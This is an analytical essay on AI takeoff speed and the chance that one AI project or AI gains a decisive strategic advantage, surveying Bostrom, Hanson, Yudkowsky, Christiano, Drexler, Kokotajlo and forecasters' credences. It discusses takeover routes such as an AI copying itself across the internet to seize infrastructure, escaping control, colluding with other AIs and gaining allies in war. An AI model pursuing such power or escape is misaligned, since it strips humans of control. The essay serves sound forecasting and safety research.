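If takeoff lasts two weeks, a project with a six-month lead finishes five and a half months before its rival begins, so the shape of the growth makes no difference. If takeoff lasts twenty years, a six-month lead matters little with either shape. The result depends heavily on when the growth comes only in the two-year case. A forecaster who is sure of a two-year takeoff and a six-month lead could therefore still be very unsure whether one project will dominate.

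The table doesn't show how large an advantage must be to count as a decisive strategic advantage. Countries with several times the output of a rival often can't dictate to it, so a 5.6-fold advantage might not be enough. A 500-fold advantage probably would be, if the leader could turn its AI's ability into weapons or wealth before anyone interfered.

Copying would change these numbers. Bostrom accepted that a leader might struggle to keep a large lead if rivals can easily copy its ideas, but he thought copying gets harder for a rival too far behind to understand what the leader is doing. An AI would also have no disgruntled employees for competitors to bribe. But he pointed out in an endnote that thieves could carry off an AI on a portable drive. If the rival in the two-year example stole the leader's AI in month 23, its six-month delay would no longer matter.

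### "Likely", under two conditions

A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would still have to use it. Bostrom thought an AI would be more likely to do so than a human group, partly because conspirators have reason to fear each other. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can push out the remaining 25, and so on. An AI that is a single agent doesn't have this problem. Better technology would also make a takeover less destructive. A state that could disarm every other state without killing anyone would be more tempted than the United States was in 1945, when a takeover would have meant nuclear war.

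In his chapter on strategy, Bostrom wrote that "a singleton is likely to emerge" if two conditions hold. The first is that the intelligence explosion favours a winner-takes-all outcome, presumably because takeoff is relatively fast. The second is that there is no extensive collaboration between projects beforehand. He gave no number, but "likely" implies a conditional probability above 50%.

To get from there to an overall probability, one would have to multiply:

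P(winner-takes-all) × P(no collaboration | winner-takes-all) × P(singleton | both)

The product is about 13% if each factor is just above 50%, and about 73% if each is 90%. Other routes to a singleton would add to either figure. Bostrom gave no number for any of the factors, so his overall probability could be anywhere in a wide range.

Bostrom expected at least a mild race between projects, and he thought states would find it hard to collaborate on something so important to their security. At the Reykjavík summit in 1986, for example, Ronald Reagan offered to share the technology of his planned missile defence with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans would not even share their milking technology.

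More collaboration might make a singleton less likely. Projects could time their takeoffs so that none got ahead of the others, or a group of states could build a superintelligence together and refuse to let the joint project rule them.

In 2006, Bostrom had judged it more likely than not that a single agency would eventually run Earth, whatever brought it about. That judgment is compatible with his 2014 one, but neither implies the other. Someone who gave a fast takeoff a 5% chance could accept the 2014 judgment, because it applies only if its conditions hold, and could accept the 2006 one because of the trend toward larger political units.

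In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also thought that a singleton could form even if several superintelligent powers came out of the takeoff. If emulations came first, one power's emulations might later invent a much better kind of AI. With research running thousands or millions of times faster than today, a lead of a few days could then be decisive, unless ideas also leaked that much faster. The powers might also sign a treaty and set up an agency strong enough to enforce it against any of them. That agency would itself be a singleton, and he thought this might happen almost immediately. His view that a slow takeoff would involve many projects therefore doesn't imply that power would stay divided.

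The winner could also be a government rather than a company or a lone AI. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff. Intelligence agencies did not seem to him to be looking very hard for such projects in 2014, but he expected them to look harder if prestigious scientists came to think that superintelligence was near.

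### Hanson's objection

Hanson answered in July 2014 with "I Still Don't Get Foom", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He defined intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. He argued that brains and computers do these tasks by combining modules, each good at part of the work, and that a system good at a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. Making such a system much more intelligent would mean improving thousands of them, which he thought would take far more innovation than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

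He based this partly on his nine years as an AI researcher, which had ended twenty years earlier. In that time he never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another, and getting many details right mattered more. He also thought most progress in software had come from cheaper hardware, which everyone can buy.

Hanson also argued that teams that improve software usually sell it, which pays for their next project and lets others build on the work. A project that keeps its improvements from rivals gives up the income it needs to grow. If better software makes further improvements easier, this helps people outside the project nearly as much as those inside. He concluded that such a project could take over only by innovating faster than everyone else combined, and he saw no way for it to do that.

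Hanson illustrated his point by imagining someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and waving it in the town square until everyone bowed down. Real industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson expected superintelligence to need the same.

He made an exception for emulations. An emulation that almost works is not very useful, so he found it plausible that ability could jump when one finally worked.

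Someone could accept everything in Hanson's post and still give event (c) or (d) a sizeable probability. Hanson described Bostrom's scenario as one in which a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources takes over within a few weeks, which is event (b), the local takeoff. But Bostrom's worked example has a takeoff that lasts a year, and he allowed for a large project or one that a state had nationalised. A government with a tenth of the world's computers would have to grow far less than a small team would, though Hanson's argument still applies to it because it would also have to stop others from copying its work.

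### What a low probability would mean for work on AI risk

In 2017, again on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that the probability of a local takeoff largely determines how much society gains from working on AI risk now. He compared AI to firms, cities and nations, most of which he considered much more powerful than most individuals, and smarter too. People control these organisations through law, competition, social norms and politics, without having to inspect their inner workings. Owners also have good reason to keep control of their organisations, since they lose money and may face lawsuits if they don't.

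Hanson saw no reason why the same methods should fail with AI, unless a single system became more powerful than everyone who might punish it. In that case, safety would depend on starting with a safe design. Otherwise, he thought society could mostly wait until it knew what advanced AI would look like, and leave the early work to its builders. The only other reason he thought could justify a large early effort was to hold all future generations to the values of his own time, and he was not convinced that this was worth attempting.

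The argument has the form of an expected value. Let p be the probability of a local takeoff, A the value of early safety work if there is one, and B its value if there isn't:

value of early work = p × A + (1 − p) × B

If B is zero, lowering p from 50% to 1% (the figure others attribute to Hanson) makes the work fifty times less valuable. If B is half of A, the same change lowers the value only from 0.75A to about 0.5A. So a low probability of foom greatly reduces the value of the work only for someone who also accepts the comparison with organisations.

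That comparison is open to doubt. The threat of a lawsuit restrains a firm only if the firm could pay for the damage and the courts still worked afterwards. AIs owned by many firms might also escape control at about the same time, and then no single AI would have to outgrow the world. Even if B is zero, a 1% chance of a very large loss could justify a lot of spending. Hanson concluded only that a low estimate can imply a much lower value.

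### Replies to Hanson

Yudkowsky had already challenged the premise that intelligence is spread over too many parts for one project to improve quickly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked how much ability a mind gains when it uses the ability it has to improve itself. If a 1% gain leads to a second gain half as large, and each later gain is half the one before, the total never exceeds about 2%. But if each gain is slightly larger than the last, growth speeds up until it reaches some limit.

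He thought human evolution was evidence for high returns. Our brains are only about three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and are built along similar lines, but we can do science and chimpanzees can't. Hanson explains this differently in his post. He says our modules differ from those of other primates just enough to let us pass on innovations, and this shared culture let us outcompete them. If Hanson is right, humans gained from sharing, and a project that works in secret would miss out on those gains. High returns would also benefit rival projects, so they don't by themselves explain why one project would win.

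In October 2017, the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson's argument about modules, because a fairly simple method had surpassed centuries of human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task and the result did not show how many such tools a general intelligence would need.

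Large language models have since strengthened Yudkowsky's side of this exchange. A single network can translate, write code and answer legal questions, although nobody built a separate module for each. But AlphaGo Zero also supports Hanson's point about copying, because Facebook released a comparable Go program less than a year later, in 2018.

Other replies accept the modules but reject the premise that a winner must innovate more than everyone else combined. A project that reads what others publish and hides its own work benefits from both. If public research makes every AI 20% better each year and the project's secret research adds another 10 percentage points, the project pulls ahead by about 8% a year, though it does only half as much innovation as the outsiders. At that rate, it would need more than 80 years to get a thousand times ahead. So a project can gain on the world without out-innovating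 it, but not fast enough to leave it behind within months. In the discussion of Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace added that if outsiders provide most of the improvement before the crossover, the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast as the project until then.

One commenter in that discussion argued that a project might not need to outproduce the world, because it could steal what others produce or concentrate on overpowering their armies. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a very successful AI firm's assets than the firm was to get away with stealing from everyone else. He was more concerned about a sudden change in which resources matter. If the ability to do AI research went from a small part of the economy to nearly all of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He did not think this very likely, and he expected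 that people could make it less likely by anticipating the change.

The same discussion covered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states with millions of subjects. Other commenters objected that the Spaniards had help from disease and large numbers of local rebels. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, for example by advising one side in a world war and ending up in charge afterwards. This is a good answer to Hanson's comparison with the rest of the world, because the rest of the world may not act together. It works less well against Hanson's point about innovation, since the Spaniards arrived with weapons and ships that the empires had no time to copy.

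Kokotajlo also answered the objection more directly in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He agreed that during the Industrial Revolution at least a few leading nations always kept each other in check. But he thought that a superintelligence, after an intelligence explosion, could have more power to innovate than the rest of the world combined. His argument shows that Hanson's requirement could be met, but it doesn't explain why only one project would have a superintelligence at the time, which is what Hanson had asked.

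Bostrom gave this verdict in 2014, before these later exchanges. He may have revised it since, so it shouldn't be quoted as his forecast for 2026.

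## Published lists of personal credences: Tomasik, Stafforini and Anthis

Bostrom named conditions under which a singleton was likely, but he gave no overall probability. Tomasik, Stafforini and Anthis have published probabilities in lists of their beliefs about philosophy, physics and the future. Each probability is given for a written statement, so readers can check which event the writer meant.

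Brian Tomasik gives a 72% chance that a singleton of some sort will eventually control Earth in *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*. This is event (a), which has no deadline. Tomasik spent four years as a software engineer at Microsoft and writes mainly about how to reduce suffering in the far future. He had published the list by 2015, when his friend Pablo Stafforini (2015) copied its figures next to Stafforini's own in *My beliefs*. Tomasik revised his list in 2016 or later, since the current version cites a paper from 2016. Stafforini (2020) answered the same questions again in November 2020 in *My beliefs, updated*.

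In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI with roughly human-level ability at all kinds of thinking.

| Claim | Tomasik, 2015 | Tomasik, 2016 or later | Stafforini, 2015 | Stafforini, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A singleton eventually controls Earth | 72% | 72% | 70% | 60% |
| AGI takeoff is soft | 70% | 70% | 55% | 60% |
| A government builds the first human-level AGI, if anyone does | 62% | 62% | 60% | 35% |
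| A world government develops before human-level AGI | 35% | 25% | 15% | 10% |

Tomasik warns that most of his numbers are "just quick intuitive guesses", and he uses numbers only because words like "probable" are even vaguer. The gap between his 72% and Stafforini's 70% is therefore meaningless. Tomasik's drop from 35% to 25% may be partly due to a change of wording, because the later version is about a "full" world government.

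Bostrom's 2006 verdict could have rested mostly on treaties or mostly on AI, and the last row helps separate the two in Tomasik's and Stafforini's estimates. Futures in which a full world government comes before AGI account for at most 25 of Tomasik's 72 percentage points. The other 47 or more must come from futures in which the world is still divided when AGI arrives, or in which AGI never arrives. For Stafforini, the same subtraction leaves at least 55 points in 2015 and 50 in 2020.

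### Why Tomasik expects a singleton after a soft takeoff

In *Predictions of AGI Takeoff Speed vs. Years Worked in Commercial Software* (2014), on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes a hard takeoff as too fast for anyone to respond or compete, and a soft takeoff as gradual enough for society to adapt and possibly for rival projects to compete. So he expects a singleton even though he thinks the takeoff will probably be soft, which would give rivals the best chance of keeping up.

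Tomasik explained his views in a Center on Long-Term Risk essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). He had long leaned toward Yudkowsky's picture of a local takeoff, without thinking much about the details. Early in 2014, a friend argued that minds as capable as ours need so much computing power that progress would be slow and would spread through society. Tomasik came to agree. He pointed out that IBM's quiz-playing program Watson took about 15 people roughly four years, even with tools that millions of others had developed, and was still a far smaller step than an AI that could take over the world.

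Tomasik also answered Bostrom's argument that funding would rise sharply once an AI reached human level. He guessed that an all-out arms race might multiply funding by 10, or perhaps 50. A fiftyfold increase would pay for 50 human-level AIs instead of one, and it wasn't obvious to him that this would matter much. He expected most of the money to come earlier, because companies and armies would not ignore an AI that was almost as clever as a person. He thought the best argument for a rapid takeoff was that digital minds can run fast and copy themselves, but any rich group close behind the leader would have the same advantages.

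He expects a singleton to form sooner or later, either because one faction takes over the world or because competing factions reach a lasting agreement. Several AIs of similar ability might keep a balance of power for a while, but he thinks competition is unstable and a singleton is stable. Human kings can lose power when their servants rebel, but a ruling computer could reprogram its servants to want to obey, so only an attack from outside could remove it.

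The argument works like a ratchet. Suppose that a divided world has a 10% chance of becoming a singleton in any given century, and that singletons never break up. After twelve centuries, the probability of a singleton is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

The 10% is invented, and Tomasik did no such calculation, but the example shows that someone can think a singleton unlikely in any particular century and still give a 72% probability to one eventually forming. The argument depends on singletons lasting. Tomasik concedes that an agreement between factions that still want different things might break down. If singletons broke up as often as they formed, the world would spend only about half its time under one.

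A single AI could also take over without a fast takeoff. An AI with only human-level ability might spread copies of itself over the internet and seize control of infrastructure, which Tomasik finds more plausible than an AI rapidly improving itself to superintelligence.

### Governments and the first AGI

In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) gave reasons for expecting a government to be first. Like Shulman and Bostrom, he expected the state to take over an advanced private project, unless the state's military was already secretly ahead. He cited the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET (the forerunner of the internet) as evidence that the American government can make technical breakthroughs when it tries. A private project might escape this if it took off before anyone noticed, stayed hidden or moved to a country that would protect it.

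In the 2013 paper, Tomasik also wrote that whoever builds the first AI can take over the world. By the 2014 essay he was unsure whether a leading country would do so, given America's restraint during its nuclear monopoly. He added that AI would allow much better surveillance than was possible in the 1940s, so a country might keep its monopoly without a war, or outcompete everyone else economically. He gave no probability that a state would dominate the world, and the 62% isn't an estimate of that.

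Stafforini changed his mind about governments more than about anything else in the table, from 60% to 35%. He also lowered the chance that the government would be the American one, if a government came first, from 65% to 45%. Multiplying the two gives the probability that the American government builds the first AGI, if anyone does:

2015: 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39

2020: 0.35 × 0.45 ≈ 0.16

He didn't explain these revisions. They are weak evidence against the idea that people simply became more worried about states over time, because they come from one person.

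### How independent the answers are

To avoid copying Tomasik, Stafforini deleted Tomasik's column from a spreadsheet, sorted the claims alphabetically and wrote down all his own answers before looking at Tomasik's. He changed none of them afterwards, so the close match on a singleton did not come from seeing Tomasik's figure of 72. But the two were friends, and Tomasik chose the claims, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

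In 2020, Stafforini also rated how resilient each belief was. He defined resilience as the likelihood that his credence would change if he thought more, but he must have meant the likelihood that it would stay the same, since he gave "high" to a claim he was 100% sure of. He gave "medium" to his 60% for a singleton, "lowish" to his figures for soft takeoff and a government coming first, and "highish" to his 10% for an early world government.

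### Anthis's 65%, 70% and 75%

Jacy Anthis (2021), in *My Answers to the Big Questions*, follows the example of Tomasik and Stafforini but writes his own claim. He gives a 75% probability that there will be only one superintelligence for long enough for it to become "more powerful than any single government". He defines superintelligence as an AGI at least ten times smarter than the average human, and admits that "times" is vague here.

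Manifold's *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* is a prediction market on the same sentence. In its comments, Anthis explained that the claim is true if the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government before anyone creates a second one, and false if the second is created first.

Anthis's claim and Tomasik's can each be true without the other. If five companies built superintelligences in the same year and the five AIs merged a century later, there would be a singleton, as Tomasik claims, but no unipolar takeoff in Anthis's sense. If one superintelligence became stronger than the United States or China, but the two countries together could still restrain it, Anthis would be right even though no singleton existed and one might never form. His wording also leaves unclear whether an AI that a government owns and commands would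 count, because such an AI is part of that government's power.

Anthis dates his revisions and gives reasons for them, so his list is the most useful of the three for studying a change of mind. He published it on 30 December 2021 and last updated it on 10 March 2026.

| Date | Median date for AGI | Unipolar takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 2062 | 65% |
| April 2022 | 2055 | 65% |
| February 2023 | 2048 | 70% |
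| November 2024 | 2036 | 75% |
| March 2026 | 2032 | 75% |

He made both increases because he expected AGI sooner, but he did not raise the unipolar figure every time he moved his AGI date earlier. He moved the date seven years earlier in both 2022 and 2023, but raised the figure only in 2023, by five points. In March 2026, he cut the remaining wait from about ten years to about six, proportionally a larger cut than in 2023, and left the figure at 75%.

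### Whether an earlier AGI favours one winner

Anthis's claim compares how long the first superintelligence needs to outgrow every government with how long the second takes to appear. If neither time changes, a single winner is just as likely whether the race ends in 2032 or 2062.

An early date for AGI might still be a sign of a fast takeoff. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* connects the two through the amount of computation needed to train an AGI. Takeoff here is the time between AI that can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that can do all of them. The paper's median guess for the training requirement is 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. If the median were 10³¹, takeoff would be significantly faster, with about a 40% chance of lasting less than a year and a 70% chance of lasting less than three. Developers would also reach a lower requirement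 sooner, so anyone who expects AGI earlier for this reason should expect a faster takeoff too.

Anthis mostly moved his date earlier for a different reason. In 2023, technical results slightly lengthened his timeline, but more money and talent were entering the field, and people had begun to see an arms race between Microsoft and Google. In 2026, he gave more weight to the resources going into the race. More money can make AGI arrive sooner, but it can also narrow the gap between the top two projects.

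Anthis's claim would be false if, to use invented numbers, the first superintelligence needed eight months to outgrow every government and a rival appeared after six. It would become true if faster progress cut the eight months to five, but false again if a better-funded race also cut the rival's delay to four. A timeline that is short because of heavy competition is therefore weak evidence about who wins. A short timeline could still reduce the number of rivals by leaving newcomers too little time to build data centres and hire staff, but one rival close behind the leader is enough to make the claim false.

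*Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that most plausible scenarios with short timelines lean toward one centre of power, either because a government works closely with the laboratories or nationalises them, or because an AI escapes control. This observation is about the scenarios people have written, and the post invites them to write others.

In March 2026, Anthis also came to think it more likely that the first AGI would need over 1% of the world's computing power to think at human speed. In that case, all the computers on Earth could run fewer than a hundred such AGIs at that speed, which would slow the leader's growth but also limit how many rivals could run their own.

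This led him to revise his estimate of the time between AGI and superintelligence, but his table and changelog word the claim in opposite ways. The table gives 77% to a gap of *less than* a year, while the changelog lowers the chance of a gap of *at least* a year from 77% to 67%. The table's 77% is probably out of date, because the table also has the old figure for another claim he revised on the same day. His reason for the change supports a lower chance of a short gap, since an AGI that needs so much hardware would be harder to improve quickly. So he probably means that a gap of less than a year has a 67% chance, but if the changelog's wording is right, that chance is 33%.

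### How much depends on a fast takeoff

Anthis gives 70% to a takeoff slower than the midpoint of the "soft" versus "hard" debate as it stood in 2021, and 75% to a unipolar takeoff. The two figures are consistent, though they may seem odd together, and they imply a probability of at least 45% that both are true.

Take 100 equally likely futures. The takeoff is not unipolar in 25 of them and not slower in 30. At most 55 futures therefore lack one or the other, and at least 45 have both. In general,

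P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1

For the three writers, this gives:

- Anthis: 0.75 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.45
- Tomasik: 0.72 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.42
- Stafforini in 2015: 0.70 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.25
- Stafforini in 2020: 0.60 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.20

Fast takeoffs account for at most 30 percentage points of either Anthis's or Tomasik's estimate, so neither man can be relying on a fast takeoff alone. If they learned that takeoff would be slow, Anthis would still have to give one winner a probability of at least 64% (0.45 ÷ 0.70), and Tomasik at least 60%. Stafforini's 2020 figures would let his estimate fall as low as 33% in that case, so it may depend much more on takeoff speed.

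Tomasik's minimum of 42% may be too high. His 70% for a soft takeoff may apply only if AGI arrives, which he considers about 80% likely. In that case, the overall probability of a soft takeoff is 56%, and the minimum falls to 28%. Errors in his two original estimates also add up, so if each is ten points too high, the minimum drops from 42% to 22%.

If Anthis does expect less than a year between AGI and superintelligence, many of his "slower" takeoffs would count as moderate rather than slow for Bostrom, who thought a moderate takeoff might or might not leave one project dominant. Tomasik's estimate includes a singleton that forms centuries after a soft takeoff, while Anthis's requires one AI to pull ahead before a second superintelligence exists. Anthis's 45% is therefore the bolder claim, and he gives no argument for it on his list.

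### Two crowd forecasts

Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, put Anthis's claim at 64% in April 2025, and the price was the same that December. In Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), forecasters choose between a singleton and a multipolar world. They gave a singleton 50% in February 2025, when there were 54 of them, and 33% in November, when there were 59. Anthis's claim may have the higher figure partly because outgrowing any single government is easier than ruling the world.

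## 2018 to 2020: Christiano's slow takeoff, Drexler's AI services and Kokotajlo's 30%

Tomasik, Stafforini and Anthis all thought a single winner more likely than not, even though they expected a fairly slow takeoff. None of them gave an observable test for telling a slow takeoff from a fast one. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slow takeoff is more likely and proposed a test based on economic statistics. According to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, takeoff is slow under this test if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

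### How slow is slow

If output doubles every T years, it grows each year by

2^(1/T) − 1

A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before a two-year doubling (41%). World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years.

The four years have to end before the one-year doubling begins. One reader noticed that the test would otherwise be trivial, because if output never falls, it at least doubles over any four years that include a one-year doubling.

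Suppose that world output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% in four successive years and then doubles in the fifth. Over the first four years, it grows by a factor of

1.10 × 1.15 × 1.25 × 1.40 ≈ 2.2

so this is a slow takeoff. If output had grown by 3% in each of those years and then doubled, the factor would have been only 1.13, and the takeoff would have been fast. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense can thus be over in about five years. Bostrom would call that a moderate takeoff.

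The test measures economic output, which may lag behind power. Kokotajlo later objected that AI could take the world past a point of no return before growth speeds up at all. For example, an AI that took control of several armies in a year of 4% growth would take the world past that point before a takeoff showed in the economic data.

### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build the worse version first. A slightly worse AGI would still transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as a better one. He expected AI that could raise growth to about 50% a year to come first, probably a few years before AI that could raise it to 100%.

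Christiano thought this pattern fits most of the history of technology, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. A bomb that almost reaches a chain reaction is nearly useless, but an AI that can do most of an engineer's work is very useful. By the same argument, he expected an AI that improves itself slowly to come before one that improves itself quickly.

Christiano thought the best argument against a slow takeoff was the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky had also relied on. If AI developed in the same way, the version just before AGI would be about as useful as a chimpanzee, and the next one could take everybody by surprise. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers try to make every version useful.

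A reader then asked about John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size as other people's. Christiano replied that the same answer applies, though less strongly, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees. This leaves open the possibility of a jump from an AI as able as an average engineer to one as able as a great scientist.

His argument also depends on developers releasing the intermediate versions. A company that kept three generations of AI to itself and then used the fourth could surprise the world even if its own engineers had seen steady progress.

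### Why readers expected many actors

Christiano contrasted a breakthrough by a small group with faster growth spread across the economy or a large firm. Many readers therefore read arguments for slow takeoff as arguments against a single winner. If everyone already has AI that is nearly as good as the best, the best AI gives its owner only a small advantage.

In discussing the chimpanzee case, Christiano said that an AI just short of AGI would "almost certainly" give its owner a decisive strategic advantage if it appeared in the world of 2018. He didn't expect this to happen, because other people would also have AI by the time such a system was built.

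Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that the post seemed to have been "pretty influential" among people concerned about AI risk. He included himself among those who had grown more sceptical of the older arguments.

But the test doesn't require growth to be shared. In an invented example, world output could double from 100 to 200 in four years while everyone except the leader grows by the usual 3% a year.

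| Leader | Output at the start | Output after four years | Required growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large country | 25 | 116 | 47% a year |
| A company | 0.1 | 88 | More than fivefold every year |

The country ends up with 58% of world output, and the takeoff still counts as slow. To reach the same share, the company would have to grow almost 900-fold with little effect on the rest of the world, which is close to the local takeoff that Hanson doubted. So a slow takeoff is strong evidence against dominance by a small project but much weaker evidence against dominance by a state.

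Other readers of the post distinguished speed from concentration. One imagined Alice, who expects growth to speed up gradually but thinks large AI projects have big advantages over small ones. Alice might agree with Christiano about the economy and still expect one project to win. The same reader suggested asking how long a lead a project needs, in both calendar time and economic doublings, and Christiano agreed that this was useful.

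### Christiano on one project's chances

In October 2018, Christiano explained on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, why he expected AI to transform the world gradually. He discussed a single winner more directly in 2019, in comments on Kokotajlo's post about soft takeoff, where he distinguished between states and companies. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes him agreeing that "it wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. He added that this will tend to take less time as progress accelerates.

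He was much more sceptical about companies. A project with more computers than everyone else combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending, and he thought it would be better described as a coalition of states. A smaller project could perhaps win if size brought enormous advantages, but then he would ask why investors had not already put far more money into it.

"It wouldn't be crazy" could describe a 5% chance as easily as a 40% chance, so it doesn't indicate a range. Christiano gave numbers for related questions in 2021, but in these remarks he described one project's chances only in words. His 2018 phrase "more likely" does imply a probability above 50% for a slow takeoff.

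### Drexler's AI services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, doubted that advanced AI would be a single agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each do certain tasks, such as translating text, designing aircraft or finding security flaws. Together they can do whatever a general superintelligence could, including building new services when someone needs them.

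In Drexler's account of self-improvement, advances in AI allow people to automate more and more human tasks, including those in AI research. Better AI therefore speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. When he wrote, developers were already using AI to search for better network designs and training methods, although people still had to decide where the programs should search.

This is an intelligence explosion in which no single system has to rewrite itself. One team's tool might find a better training method, a second team might use it to design a faster chip, and a third might train the next tool on that chip. The improvement happens across many stable products that people can test before they use them. Drexler saw little reason to give a translation program the ability to develop AI, since that would not make it a better translator.

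Drexler thought a self-improving agent of the kind Yudkowsky described would still be possible, but he expected it to arrive in a world that already had superintelligent AI services, so defenders could prepare for it. Like Christiano, he accepted that a very powerful AI might come but expected everyone else to be stronger by then than they are today.

The defence would fail if the services colluded with the agent. Drexler argued that people can readily prevent superintelligent systems from colluding, partly because collusion is easy to disrupt. The defence will be less reassuring to anyone who, like Kokotajlo, expects advanced AIs to cooperate closely.

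Drexler came closest to judging whether one AI would dominate when he wrote that we can expect the capacity for AI research to be "distributed widely". Elsewhere he wrote that automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, that accelerating progress could lead to strong centralisation, and that AI could provide decisive strategic advantages. These statements suggest that he thought one AI agent was unlikely to end up in charge of the world, but they give no probability and don't imply a range.

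Drexler was even less definite about people or states using AI to dominate. A few owners could control many services, and he described one force that favours this. A company that collects data from every car it has sold can train its software on millions of miles of driving a day, which a newcomer can't match. He also thought his work shifted attention from what AI systems might choose to do toward what humans might choose to do with them. A government that controlled the best services in every field could dominate all other governments without any AI having aims of its own.

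### Kokotajlo's 30%

Kokotajlo published his post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, in August 2019, and AI Impacts republished it in September. He had heard Christiano say that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo assumed this was right but argued that there was still a "30%+ chance" that one AI project, or one AI, would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to.

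The figure is a conditional estimate for event (c), in which a project could take over whether or not it does. It says nothing about fast takeoffs, in which most people would expect a single winner to be more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a soft takeoff a 60% chance, accepts Kokotajlo's 30% for that case and puts the chance at 90% for a fast takeoff:

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54

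The overall probability that some project could take over would be 54%, but only 18 percentage points of that would come from the case Kokotajlo discussed.

He worried that an AI with the wrong goals might take over from inside the leading project. He did not expect a human group to use the advantage to conquer the world, and thought a project that had built a safe AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. He called his reasoning an argument by analogy, at best one among many, and said he was not very confident in it.

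### A world thirty years behind

Kokotajlo began with the military value of being ahead, which he measured with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If one side is rated d points above the other, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points gives a 91% chance of winning. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above both Poland and the entire world of 1910. He put the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which gives them a 15% chance.

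He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, he said that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that other ships made those obsolete about a decade later. By "obsolete" he meant roughly that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together. He expected fighter planes to beat those built 30 years earlier until the newer planes ran out of ammunition. He also pointed to the colonial empires, in which small, technologically advanced countries defeated much larger ones. He thought any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not been in the way.

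These examples are better evidence about battles than about ruling the world. One reader objected that Germany's 1939 army would have run out of fuel in 1910 because industry then could not have supplied it. Kokotajlo at first thought Germany would conquer western Europe before that happened, but then conceded that the reader might be right. Another reader said that the dreadnought, a better battleship design, had given little lasting advantage because every country with suitable shipyards switched to it. Germany had its own about three years after Britain.

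The examples are also about large countries. One commenter pointed out that a project with a budget of a billion dollars a year had about 1/100,000 of the world's income. Its income would have to double about 17 times to match the world's, while a country that started with an eighth would need three doublings. So 30 years might be enough for a great power but far too little for a company. Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor measure of who can take over, and again cited Cortés, who had an even smaller share of the income of the region he conquered.

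### The lead that a faster world requires

Kokotajlo reasoned that if technology moves 10 times as fast, a project needs only a tenth of the lead to be equally far ahead. A 30-year lead then becomes three years, and at 100 times the speed it becomes 0.3 years, or less than four months. The table also converts a six-month lead into its equivalent at the old pace.

| Speed-up | Lead equal to 30 years at the old pace | Six-month lead, in years at the old pace |
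|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 years | 5 |
| 30 times | 1 year | 15 |
| 60 times | 6 months | 30 |
| 100 times | 3.6 months | 50 |

Kokotajlo described a takeoff in which the leading companies go quiet, and some get huge investments or become state projects. The front-runner begins a year ahead, but spying, sales and leaks cut its lead to six months. He wrote that six months would by then be worth 15 to 150 years at the old pace. But a speed-up of 10 to 100 times makes six months worth only 5 to 50 years. His figures require a speed-up of 30 to 300 times. At the low end of Christiano's range, the front-runner is therefore far less than 30 years ahead. Kokotajlo thought that a takeover at this point was "perhaps still not probable".

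Kokotajlo expected the leader to pull ahead by using public research while keeping its own secret, so it wouldn't need to produce more innovations than everyone else combined. He added that having more ideas should also help a project find new ones, which would widen the gap.

### Money and secrecy

A project that hoards its discoveries still needs funding. Kokotajlo noted that DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He thought a leading project could survive for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government.

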